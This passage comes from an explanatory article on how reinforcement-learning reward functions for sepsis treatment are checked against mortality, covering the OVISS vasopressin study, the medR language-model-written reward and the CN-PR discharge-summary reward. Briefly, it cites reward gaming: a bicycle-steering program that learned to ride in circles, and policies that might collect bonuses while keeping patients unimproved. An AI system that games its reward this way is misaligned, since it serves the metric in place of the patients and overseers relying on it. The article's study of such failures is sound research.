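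To get one figure for the whole hospital, researchers can use importance sampling for a single decision, weighting each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment that patient received. Only one in ten mild cases was treated, so each treated mild patient counts as ten. Nine in ten severe cases were treated, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The weighted deaths among the treated are then 2 × 10 + 72 × 1.11 = 100 per 1,000, which is the correct 10%. The same calculation for the untreated gives 16%.

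The correction depends on how accurately severity is recorded. Suppose 20 of the 200 severe patients look mild in the data, although clinicians recognised them as severe and treated 18. The "mild" group now contains 98 treated patients with a mortality of 9.4%, and 722 untreated patients with a mortality of 5.2%. After adjustment for recorded severity, estimated mortality is 14.9% with treatment and 15.0% without. Misrecording the severity of 2% of the hospital's patients has hidden almost all of the treatment's benefit. If 100 severe patients look mild, the adjusted figures are 24.1% with treatment and 11.2% without, and a reward function that penalises treatment again passes validation.

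The AI Clinician may have had gaps of this kind. Ji and colleagues describe a patient who collapsed because of advanced lung cancer and later died. The model recommended restricted fluid and vasopressors, and it predicted survival in every simulation of that treatment. They suspected that the model had too little information about underlying illnesses such as cancer.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) looked for hidden differences in severity within the clusters that such models each treat as a single state. If patients in the same cluster are alike, those in septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) should get about the same vasopressor dose as those who are not. In ordinary clusters, the patients in shock got much more, so clinicians were using information that the clusters had lost.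 A learning system that cannot tell these patients apart associates light treatment with survival and recommends it for all of them.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight to measurements that correlate with treatment and outcome before forming the clusters. In the improved model, mortality fell steadily as estimated action value rose across 20 bins, as the return curve requires. But a policy of no vasopressor and minimal fluid had about the same estimated value as the clinicians' care. Either vasopressors and additional fluid do almost nothing on average, or the model still groups together patients whose illness differs in severity.

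### The vasopressin study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (JAMA, 2025), uses a much stronger, modern form of the agreement check. Patients in septic shock usually get norepinephrine first, and OVISS studied the decision clinicians must make each hour about whether to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

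The team learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. The rule would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 for clinicians.

For every hour, the researchers recorded whether the clinicians' action matched the rule. They then compared the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) with and without agreement, weighting patients by the inverse probability of their treatment. This weighting is the correction from the worked example, repeated each hour to account for changes in severity. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.91, so agreement was associated with 19% lower odds of death. The finding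 was consistent across the three external datasets.

The team also tried three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L. Following any of them was associated with higher odds of death than the clinicians' usual practice. This analysis is an important improvement on the dose-difference curve, which gave a favourable result even for random doses.

The researchers used two negative controls to check for remaining bias. Agreement with the rule should not predict whether a death falls in an odd or an even hour, and they found no significant association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). They also found no significant association between mortality and a fixed policy of starting vasopressin two hours into shock (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). These results are reassuring but imprecise, because the intervals are wide enough to allow a bias about as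 large as the reported benefit.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result away. When an outcome is common, the usual method starts with the square root of the odds ratio, which is 0.90 here, and inverts it to get R = 1.11. The E-value is R + √(R(R − 1)), or 1.46. An unrecorded factor would have to change both the chance of agreement and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46, after accounting for everything already in the model. The same calculation for the weaker end of the odds ratio's interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a factor of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant.

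For example, the data did not include where the infection was or how quickly doctors controlled its source, such as by draining an abscess. A team that controls the source promptly may also start vasopressin promptly. The researchers suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

The result also depended on how they set up the learning. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1. The association also lost significance with two-hour windows, and when every part of the reward had equal weight. Kalimouttou and colleagues used only past records and ran no clinical trial, although *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, calls OVISS a prospective validation study. They called for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

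### Later evidence on starting vasopressin

A similar check has since linked agreement with another hospital's rule to lower mortality. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covers 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when clinicians followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment for severity and other factors, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high when clinicians departed from the protocol.

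The OVISS rule would often break this protocol, since at least half of its starts came at norepinephrine doses of 0.20 or less. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because most departures from the protocol were failures to give vasopressin at high norepinephrine doses, where the OVISS rule might also have given it. But De Nadal's figures imply that about 63 of the 98 patients treated according to protocol never got vasopressin and never reached the norepinephrine dose that called for it. These patients were less ill, which partly explains the protocol's good result. De Nadal warns that the adjustment may not have removed this kind of bias.

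Randomised trials avoid confounding by severity because chance decides who gets which treatment. The trials before OVISS give little reason to expect a large effect. According to The Bottom Line's critical-care review *OVISS*, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality. Kalimouttou and colleagues note that in one of them, VASST, patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.10).

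VASSPR tests timing more directly. A University of Aberdeen trial listing describes it as a comparison of lower and higher thresholds for adding vasopressin. The trial randomises whole groups of patients to one strategy and later switches them to the other. It is probably the trial behind Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), an October news report that researchers at Intermountain Health had found no survival benefit from giving a septic shock drug earlier.

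If so, the result counts against the simplest reading of OVISS, that starting vasopressin sooner saves lives. It does not settle whether the OVISS rule works, because the rule also selects patients by lactate, SOFA score and time since shock began. According to its registry entry on Syfrah, a smaller pilot trial, CASPER, is testing whether software in the hospital record system can randomise patients to early or standard vasopressin and get clinicians to follow the assignment. A trial of the OVISS rule would need a similar system, with recommendations that change every hour.

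## A process reward written by a language model and tested against mortality

Trials like these test a finished treatment rule, but researchers have to choose a reward function before they can train one. In February 2026, Xu and colleagues presented medR, a system that uses patient outcomes to make that choice. A language model writes 20 candidate reward functions as code, and the system picks one based on how its returns correlate with recorded patient outcomes.

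Xu and colleagues applied medR to three treatments. They used 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV for sepsis, 2,168 patients from eICU (a database covering many American hospitals) for mechanical ventilation, and 857 patients from Amsterdam for dialysis. In each dataset, they used 70% of patients to train policies, 10% to develop the reward, 10% to test the policies and 10% to test the reward. That leaves about 750 patients for testing the sepsis reward, 217 for the ventilation reward and 86 for the dialysis reward.

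### How medR builds a reward

The system first calculates statistics for every measurement in the records, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with each treatment. A language model uses these statistics to pick the seven measurements that best indicate the patient's condition, following instructions to avoid fixed characteristics such as age and anything that mainly reflects the treatment. The model repeats the task several times, the system keeps measurements that appear in at least 60% of the answers, and clinicians review the result. For sepsis, the final list was SOFA score, lactate, base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), urine output, blood pressure and heart rate.

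The model then writes code for a potential function, Φ, which scores how healthy a patient looks at a given time:

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) × Σ ω_f × S_f × U_f

For each measurement f, S_f is a score from 0 to 1 for how close the value is to a healthy one, U_f is a weight that shrinks as the reading gets older, and ω_f is the measurement's importance. The factor δ(t) shrinks the whole score as the stay goes on.

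The paper prints a sample of the sepsis code. Lactate gets the full score up to 1.6 mmol/L, and the score halves with about every 1.4 mmol/L above that. The blood pressure score peaks at 75 mmHg and falls on either side. A six-hour-old reading has 37% of the weight of a new one, and δ(t) halves every 48 hours.

The reward for each hour is the change in potential minus a cost for treatment:

R = γΦ(next state, t + 1) − Φ(current state, t) − λC(action)

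In the sepsis code, fluids and vasopressors each have levels from 0 to 4, and the code subtracts 0.0625 points per hour for each level. The penalty for the highest dose of both is 0.5 points an hour. The code limits the potential to between 0 and 1, so the penalty for two hours at that dose equals the most points that a change in health can be worth.

Xu and colleagues worry that a policy might keep a patient stable but unimproved to collect a bonus every hour. Rewarding changes in health, instead of health itself, prevents this. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a similar failure in a 1998 experiment. Researchers rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for steering away, and the program learned to ride in circles.

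### Choosing by three correlations

The main criterion for choosing among the 20 candidates is survival fitness. For each patient's trajectory τ, Xu and colleagues define a ground-truth score

G(τ) = 1 if the patient survived, otherwise 0, plus the share of hours with |SOFA − baseline SOFA| < 2

where the baseline is the score on admission to intensive care. Survival fitness is the correlation between the return and this score:

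J_surv = ρ(return, G)

SOFA scores are whole numbers, so the second part of G is the share of time a patient stays within one point of the baseline. The printed formula therefore penalises improvement too, although Xu and colleagues describe this part as capturing increases in SOFA. As a result, G is nearly the same for a survivor whose score quickly falls from 10 to 4 and stays there (slightly above 1) as for a patient who stays at 10 throughout and then dies (exactly 1).

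It also makes the reward and the test overlap, because SOFA is part of the reward for all three treatments. Suppose 20% of patients die, the share of stable hours has a standard deviation of 0.3, and this share is unrelated to survival. A return that correlates at 0.8 with the stable share and not at all with survival would still have a survival fitness of 0.48. The overlap could also lower the fitness, since the reward is higher when the SOFA score falls and G is higher when it stays the same. Reporting the correlation with survival alone would avoid the problem. Clinical trials provide evidence on the separate question of whether lowering a patient's SOFA score saves lives.

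The other two criteria are confidence and competence. Confidence fitness is higher when patients with recent measurements have higher returns. Competence fitness is the correlation between the return and a separate estimate of health gained minus a penalty for the dose. The system discards any candidate that another one beats on all three criteria, then picks the remaining candidate closest to an ideal reward that would be best on all three.

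| Dataset | Survival fitness | Confidence fitness | Competence fitness | Survival fitness without potential differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Ventilation | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Dialysis | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for survival gets high survival fitness by definition. The same reasoning applies to medR's other two scores, confidence and competence, although the researchers do not say so. The language model is instructed to give less weight to old readings and to penalise higher doses, and following those instructions raises the two scores.

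### Testing the winner on new patients

Picking the best of 20 candidate rewards tends to inflate the winner's measured correlation, because chance errors help determine which one wins. Suppose every candidate reward for dialysis had a true correlation of 0.60 with the ground truth. If the chance errors were independent, the winner's measured correlation would average about 0.73 when tested on 86 patients and about 0.64 on 750. The real inflation is probably smaller, since similar rewards tested on the same patients tend to have similar errors, and medR does not select on survival fitness alone.

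Re-measuring the winning reward on patients who were not used to select it removes this inflation. The patient split makes this possible, but Xu and colleagues do not specify which patients the published fitness values come from. They say they use the fitness scores both to select and to evaluate rewards, and defend this by arguing that the scores are not a training objective. But selecting a reward by its score is enough to inflate that score, even without training on it.

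The dialysis correlation would be imprecise even if it had been measured on held-out patients. With 86 patients, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.72, which includes the 0.54 for the version without potential differences.

The sepsis reward also appears to have gone through more selection than the method section describes. Comments in the printed code attribute parts of it to several "champions", such as the candidate with the best competence score. This suggests that a person or a language model combined the winners of an earlier round into a new reward. Each such round needs data that the final test does not use.

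### Mortality as the test instead of the reward

The paper distinguishes reward from fitness, following earlier work on motivation in learning systems. Reward is the signal a system learns from, and fitness is an outside measure of how well it does. The two need not be the same, because a system with limited data may do better learning from a more informative signal than from the final result.

The main argument for leaving mortality out of the reward is that survival depends partly on chance. Xu and colleagues call the likely result "superstitious learning", in which a policy credits treatments that merely happened to precede survival. They also object that using a later death introduces hindsight into training, when the reward should depend only on what clinicians knew at the time. This objection is weaker, because a policy trained on outcomes still makes its decisions from current information,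 and clinical studies also use later outcomes to judge earlier treatment.

As evidence, they compare medR with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death in intensive care. Among sepsis survivors, the policy trained on this outcome reward chose the clinicians' action in 25.4% of hours, compared with 27.7% for medR. But agreeing with clinicians more often does not make a policy better than theirs. The outcome reward's policy also had the worst estimated value of all those compared for sepsis and ventilation, though for dialysis its value was close to medR's.

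Keeping mortality out of the reward makes the outcome check less circular. Xu and colleagues plot mortality against cumulative reward for each dataset. If mortality falls steadily as the reward rises, they take this as evidence that the reward correctly identifies patients at risk. They judge that the hand-written process rewards correlate poorly with mortality.

Mortality still influenced the design, because the team gave the language model each measurement's correlation with death, both when it chose the measurements and when it wrote the reward. A return built from measurements that predict death should correlate with death, so finding that mortality falls as return rises is weaker evidence for this reward than for one written from medical knowledge alone. The paper also doesn't report whether the team excluded test patients when calculating those correlations.

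### Most of the potential cancels out

Write Φ₀ for the potential at the start, Φ₁ for the potential an hour later, and so on. Leaving out treatment costs, the discounted return over three hours is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they vanish. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The same cancellation works over any number of hours T, and the full return is

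return = γ^T Φ_T − Φ₀ − λ Σ γ^t C(action at t)

Xu and colleagues prove this in an appendix. Their mortality plot therefore tests only how patients looked at the start and end of the record, how long the record was, and how much treatment they received, and not what happened to their health in between.

This contradicts the paper's claim that the time factor δ(t) forces a policy to stabilise patients early. A patient who stabilises in hour 5 of a 48-hour record gets the same total credit as one who stabilises in hour 47, if both end in the same condition after the same treatment. The factor favours early recovery only if recovery also makes the record end sooner.

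To give a sense of how much each part matters, the table applies the printed sepsis code to three invented patients with 48-hour records. It uses the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and treats the health score as the potential before δ(t) reduces it.

| Patient | Health score, start → end | Dose level of both drugs | Potential part of return | Treatment cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild case, stays well | 0.7 → 0.8 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
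| Severe case, recovers | 0.3 → 0.7 | 2 | −0.08 | 9.57 | −9.65 |
| Severe case, deteriorates | 0.3 → 0.1 | 4 | −0.27 | 19.13 | −19.40 |

The returns are in the order an outcome check requires, but almost entirely because of the treatment cost. The potential part alone gives the lowest value to the mild case, the patient who was healthiest throughout. After 48 hours, δ(t) and the discount together reduce the final health score to 31% of its size, while the initial score is subtracted in full, so patients who arrive in good condition start at a disadvantage.

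These calculations are inferred from the sample code, and the reward behind the published plot may differ. The potential in the sample also includes an undefined competence term, but it stays between 0 and 1 whatever that term is, so the potential part of the return stays between −1 and 1. With discounting, treatment penalties can reach about 26 over 72 hours, the longest possible sepsis record. If the team added up the rewards without discounting, the penalties could reach 36 and outweigh the potential part even more.

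Because sicker patients get more treatment, a penalty of this size can produce a falling mortality curve by itself, as happened in the invented hospital with the reward that subtracted a point for treating. The ventilation reward has a similar penalty, which grows with the oxygen concentration, and clinicians raise that concentration when a patient's lungs are failing.

The comparison without potential differences is some evidence against this explanation. In sepsis, removing them lowered survival fitness from 0.68 to 0.44. If only the treatment penalty remained, the potential contributes more than the sample code suggests. But Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward no longer distinguishing between maintaining health and improving it, which implies that this version still rewarded good health every hour. Its return would then also have grown with length of stay. Plotting mortality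 against the potential part and the treatment penalty separately would settle the question.

### Length of stay and freshness of data

Even without treatment, length of stay can produce a falling curve. Suppose two patients improve from a health score of 0.5 to 0.8, but one record lasts 24 hours and the other 72. The potential part of the return is −0.06 for the shorter record and −0.36 for the longer one. If patients with longer records die more often, mortality will fall as the return rises, even though the two patients' health scores improved equally. If most deaths come early, mortality will rise with the return.

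The effect is stronger for ventilation, where records can last up to 14 days. After a week, the discount and time factor have reduced the final health score to less than 2% of its original size, so the return contains almost no information about the patient's condition at the end.

In the printed sepsis code, a third of the potential also comes directly from how recent the measurements are. Taking new readings raises this part of the potential, whatever the results. Clinicians usually test patients more often when they are worried about them, so the potential partly reflects how closely the staff were watching. Xu and colleagues include this term to discourage a policy from relying on old data, but the policy chooses only fluids and vasopressors, so it cannot order a test.

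### Why a treatment cost may still be useful

Including a penalty for treatment in the reward can distort the check against mortality but still improve the policy. Xu and colleagues argue that without this penalty, a policy may keep raising doses in a way that masks a patient's decline. They report that policies trained on hand-written rewards tended to give higher doses than those trained with medR.

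Earlier work on sepsis lends some support to this concern. In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019) also rewarded changes in a patient's condition. They trained a model to predict death from current measurements and rewarded the fall in the predicted log-odds of death, which is the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting log-odds minus the final log-odds. The reward did not penalize treatment, and their neural network's policy recommended the highest level of both fluid and vasopressor 3.8 times as often as doctors gave it.

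Peng and colleagues suspected a fault in the neural network, so the missing cost may not be the reason. Checking their reward against real outcomes would be close to meaningless anyway, because its return is a change in predicted mortality. They chose this reward partly because they could not reliably evaluate policies on mortality itself.

### A correct reward can fail the check

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding potential differences to a reward does not change which policy is best. The result follows from the same cancellation. Over an endless sequence of decisions, the discounted final potential shrinks to zero and only −Φ₀ remains. As Klassen points out, this shifts the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so it cannot change which one is best.

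The returns do change, however, and by different amounts for patients who start in different conditions, so an outcome check can reject a reward that leads to the right policy. In the invented hospital with 800 mild and 200 severe cases, suppose the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. The return then has a perfect negative correlation with mortality, because it depends only on whether the patient survives. Suppose we then add potential differences to this reward without discounting, where the potential is 500 for a mild case on arrival, 100 for a severe case on arrival, and zero once the stay is over.

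| Group | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, survived | +100 | −400 |
| Mild, died | −100 | −600 |
| Severe, survived | +100 | 0 |
| Severe, died | −100 | −200 |

The 200 patients with the highest returns are now the severe cases, and 42% of them died, compared with 4.75% of the other 800. Mortality now rises with return instead of falling, but the best policy is unchanged. Comparing only patients with the same starting potential would restore the original result.

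*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) notes this weakness in its comparison of methods for measuring how similar two rewards are. The correlation between the returns of two rewards can change when a potential difference is added to one of them, even though the addition does not affect the best policy. The paper's own method removes the effect of any potential, then compares the rewards step by step over a wide range of possible transitions, instead of over whole trajectories. But the method needs a second reward for comparison, and a hospital has no complete reward for good treatment.

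### Why the theorem does not cover medR

The guarantee requires an original reward, and medR has none. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates rewards that add guidance to an existing goal from those that replace it, and counts reward code written by language models as a replacement unless it accompanies the original reward. Xu and colleagues accept this and prove that their treatment cost can change the best policy.

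The end of the record is another obstacle. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that when trajectories are finite, the guarantee holds if the potential is zero at the final step. In the paper's example, a program can finish in a place with a reward of 100 points and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the final step is worth about 110 points in the better place and 990 in the worse one, so the program learns to go to the worse one. The same problem arises when a trajectory stops after a fixed number of steps, as many sepsis records do 48 hours after diagnosis.

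Setting medR's final potential to zero would not help, because medR has no reward for survival. The return would be −Φ₀ minus the penalties for treatment, so the best policy would be never to treat anyone. Only the final potential represents recovery. Maximising this reward means getting patients to look healthy at the end of the record with as little treatment as possible, which is not the same as keeping them alive after the record ends.

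### Comparing the check with the estimated policies

Xu and colleagues also trained policies on each reward and estimated the policies' values by weighted importance sampling. This gives a rough test of whether rewards that track outcomes better also lead to better policies. The table shows the sepsis results, and medR's estimate comes from the version that used GPT-4.

| Reward for training | Relationship with outcomes | Estimated policy value (95% interval) |
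|---|---|---|
| medR | survival fitness 0.68 | −12.37 (−13.12 to −11.63) |
| SOFA score only | judged poorly correlated with mortality | −13.12 (−14.03 to −12.24) |
| GPT-5, written in one pass | survival fitness 0.73 | −28.68 (−31.08 to −25.75) |
| ±100 for survival or death | contains the outcome | −45.34 (−46.53 to −44.02) |

The clinicians' value was −54.50. GPT-5 wrote its reward from a description of the task and a list of measurements, without medR's instructions on the parts of a reward. Its return correlated better with the ground truth than medR's did, but the resulting policy had a much worse estimated value. The SOFA reward did nearly as well as medR despite its poor relationship with mortality, and the two intervals overlap. The paper's headline figure for sepsis is a 77.3% improvement over clinicians, and the same calculation gives 75.9% for the SOFA reward.

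If these estimates are right, the outcome check poorly predicted which sepsis reward would produce the best policy. Xu and colleagues would answer that this is why medR uses three criteria. GPT-5's reward had a competence fitness of only 0.50, which they interpret as a sign that it achieves good outcomes through inefficient or unsafe treatment. They may be right, but their explanation implies that correlation with survival is not enough to validate a reward.

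Xu and colleagues graded all the policies by a reward that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had written, to avoid grading each policy by the reward it was trained on. This is fairer than using medR's own reward, but the resulting estimates are still not estimates of deaths, and their units are hard to interpret. Under the printed sepsis code, the discounted return over 72 hours cannot fall below about −27, so the clinicians' −54.50 must come from a reward with a different scale or form. If DeepSeek's reward also penalises treatment, it would favour policies trained to treat less.

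The estimator may favour them too. The same weighted method ranked a policy of no treatment above all others in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, because the patients whose treatment matched it were less ill. Peng and colleagues warn that importance sampling can have high selection bias when a policy differs greatly from clinicians' practice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* describes the underlying problem as a drift towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

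To limit this drift, that 2026 paper uses a language model to propose treatments close to clinicians' practice and a separate model to pick among them by estimated long-term value.

Few patients match a policy for long when it makes a decision every hour. The medR policy chose the clinicians' exact combination of doses in 26% of hours. If agreement were independent from hour to hour, about one patient in 700,000 would match it for ten hours in a row. In practice, agreement comes in runs, and a policy that spreads its probability over several actions gives partial weight to more patients. But Xu and colleagues give no effective sample size, so readers cannot tell how many patients the narrow intervals depend on.

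The sepsis pattern does not hold in the other two datasets. For ventilation, medR's estimate was −18.96 with GPT-4, clearly better than the −24.97 of the hand-written process reward. For dialysis, medR scored −34.73 and the simple outcome reward −34.95, a difference too small to rank them because every reward had an interval at least 25 points wide.

A better test would use all 20 candidates for each treatment. Researchers could train a policy on each candidate, estimate deaths under each policy on held-out patients, and check whether candidates with higher survival fitness produce policies with fewer estimated deaths. The published sepsis comparison gives survival fitness for only two of the rewards in its table, and the one with higher fitness had more estimated deaths.

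## A reward learned from discharge summaries

In medR, a language model writes the reward as code. CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards), which Tan and colleagues presented in April 2026, instead uses a language model to grade discharge summaries, the accounts doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. A neural network then learns which measurements and doses go with good grades.

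The team used 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, of which 3,877 (15.3%) ended in death. The records cover the same period around the start of sepsis as those in Raghu and colleagues' study, with the same four-hour windows and 25 dose combinations.

### From a summary to a reward

The language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gives each summary a score from 1 to 5.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
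| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survived with severe unresolved complications, or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The model also rates from 0 to 1 how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment. In the paper's example, a patient arrived with low blood pressure, needed a vasopressor briefly, received two coronary stents and went home. The model gave this summary a score of 4 and a relevance of 0.82. The stents probably contributed to the good result, but the learning system controls only fluids and vasopressors, so it credits the result to those treatments.

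The scores become preferences between pairs of patients. If patient i has a higher score than patient j, the network should give i the higher return, R. For each pair, training reduces the loss

Δ η_i η_j × log(1 + exp(m − (R_i − R_j)))

where Δ is the difference in scores, η_i and η_j are the two relevance ratings, and m is a margin that grows with Δ. The loss becomes small once R_i exceeds R_j by more than the margin. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevances of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, while a pair with scores of 5 and 4 and relevances of 0.9 has a weight of only 0.81.

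The network calculates a reward for each four-hour window from 48 measurements and the two doses, and the return is the sum of these rewards. The scores constrain only this sum. They also describe the whole hospital stay, but the record stops 48 hours after diagnosis. If a patient has a stroke in the second week, the lower score reduces the rewards for doses given in the first two days.

After training, the team passes each step's reward through a tanh function, which limits it to between −1 and 1. As Tan and colleagues point out, this preserves the order of individual rewards, but it can change the order of returns. For example, rewards of 3 and −1 add up to 2, which is more than the 1.8 from two rewards of 0.9, but after tanh (with a scale of 1) the totals are 0.23 and 1.43. The final reward can therefore reverse preferences that the network had learned correctly.

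### Agreement with clinicians

Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The model matched a clinician's score exactly 72.2% of the time, about as often as two clinicians matched each other (73.6%), and was within one point 98.9% of the time. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements most, was 0.910 between the model and clinicians and 0.917 between clinicians. Agreement on relevance was weaker, at 0.661 and 0.684.

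Some of this agreement is easy to get, because a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died. For example, a group of 100 patients might include 3 with a score of 1, 12 with a 2, 10 with a 3, 45 with a 4 and 30 with a 5. Two raters who always agreed on who died, but otherwise assigned scores at random in these proportions, would have a kappa of about 0.67. The reported 0.91 is well above that, so the model seems to score the summaries much as clinicians do.

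Clinicians who read the same summary as the model are subject to the biases in it. Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2026), in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, note that summaries may be the most complete account of a patient's care but are finalised afterwards. The people who write them therefore know the patient's outcome. A doctor may call a patient's shock "refractory" partly because the patient died of it, and the model and the three clinicians would all take the description at face value. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may inherit biases from both the documentation and the language model.

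### Mortality in the training labels

Scores 1 and 2 are reserved for patients who died, so the labels already contain the outcome that the reward is later checked against. The weights increase that outcome's influence. In the imaginary group of 100, pairs of one patient who died and one who survived make up 37% of all pairs with different scores, but they account for 56% of the total weight if relevance is equal, because their scores are further apart.

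The labels also reflect severity. The language model receives each patient's initial SOFA score and length of stay, with instructions to treat them only as context. The instructions for score 2 also mention metastatic cancer, frailty and multiple organ failure on arrival. So among patients who died, one who had little chance of survival on arrival tends to get a higher score than one who deteriorated unexpectedly, and the network learns to assign a higher reward to the first patient's trajectory.

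Tan and colleagues kept 20% of the trajectories for testing. Testing on other patients exposes a network that has memorised which training patients did well. The finished reward uses only measurements and doses, so to give a low return to a new patient who will die, the network must have learned patterns in them that are associated with death. One weakness is that the team split the data by trajectory and kept one intensive care stay per hospital admission, so a patient admitted twice could be in both the training and test data.

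Testing on held-out patients does not make mortality an independent test, however. A network trained to predict death would pass the same test, and that would not show it had learned what good treatment is. Only differences among survivors can show that the summaries add something.

On the test patients, the average reward per step had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the scores. (Spearman's correlation compares the order of two sets of values instead of the values themselves.) In the imaginary group, a reward that separated deaths from survivors perfectly but put patients in random order within each group would reach only about 0.41. The reward therefore probably distinguishes good recoveries from poor ones, as its designers intended.

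### Correlations in two hospitals

The team then compared returns with recorded outcomes. For a second test, they trained a version of the reward on the measurements that MIMIC-IV shares with the Amsterdam database. They applied it unchanged to 4,404 Amsterdam patients, of whom 966 (21.9%) died. The table gives Spearman correlations for Massachusetts and then Amsterdam.

| Reward | Mortality | Days free of organ support | Time to shock resolution | Vasopressor use |
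|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 / −0.69 | 0.48 / 0.74 | −0.22 / −0.36 | −0.30 / −0.45 |
| CN-PR without relevance weights | −0.55 / −0.68 | 0.44 / 0.72 | −0.19 / −0.31 | −0.26 / −0.43 |
| Mortality only | −0.64 / −0.76 | 0.38 / 0.68 | −0.08 / −0.27 | −0.15 / −0.11 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 / −0.72 | 0.30 / 0.67 | −0.03 / −0.20 | −0.08 / −0.11 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 / −0.56 | 0.22 / 0.60 | −0.12 / −0.26 | −0.17 / −0.34 |
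| CN-PR with shuffled scores | 0.03 / 0.06 | −0.06 / −0.04 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.06 |

NEWS2 is an early warning score based on vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure. The NEWS2 reward and the SOFA and lactate reward also include a final reward or penalty for the patient's outcome, so every unshuffled reward in the table incorporates some information about mortality.

CN-PR had a stronger and more consistent association with recovery than the other rewards did. In Massachusetts it also had the highest correlation with where patients went after discharge, 0.59 compared with 0.40 or 0.41 for the mortality-only, SOFA and NEWS2 rewards. But two of the other rewards correlated more strongly with mortality in both hospitals, so Tan and colleagues are wrong to include mortality among the outcomes for which they describe CN-PR's associations as stronger and more consistent.

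But the recovery measures overlap with the reward. Days free of organ support are days in the first week when the patient is alive and off vasopressors, ventilation and dialysis. Shock is resolved once the patient has gone 12 hours without vasopressors or low blood pressure. The reward function takes the vasopressor dose and ventilation as inputs, so a return that falls with each dose will correlate with both measures whether or not giving the drug was the right decision. Discharge destination also overlaps with the reward, because the language model reads it in the summary before scoring the patient.

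### The limit of a rank correlation with death

Spearman's correlation with a yes-or-no outcome has a limit well below 1 in magnitude, which is why even a reward made only of mortality reaches just −0.64. A correlation of −0.57 is therefore closer to the maximum than it sounds.

Suppose 10 patients all have different returns and the two with the lowest returns die. The returns separate the patients who died from the survivors perfectly, but the correlation is only 0.70 because the returns rank the eight survivors from third to tenth, while their outcomes are all the same.

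The general limit comes from ranking n patients by return from 1 to n. Let p be the share who died, and let AUC be the chance that a random survivor has a higher return than a random patient who died. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, a standard graph for judging predictions. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) gives the usual rule for ties, which assigns tied patients the average of their ranks. The outcome then has only two ranks, so coding it as 0 and 1 gives the same correlation.

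The size of a correlation between ranks and a 0-or-1 outcome is

(difference between the groups' average ranks) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ (standard deviation of the ranks)

The AUC gives the difference in average ranks. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) sets out the link, which is that the AUC equals the Mann–Whitney statistic U, a count based on one group's ranks, divided by the number of possible pairs. Rearranging this gives a difference of n(AUC − ½). The standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to n is about n/√12. The n cancels, leaving

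|Spearman correlation| = (2 AUC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

if no two returns are equal. The first factor measures how well the reward separates deaths from survivors, and it is 1 for perfect separation. The second depends only on the death rate, and it is the limit.

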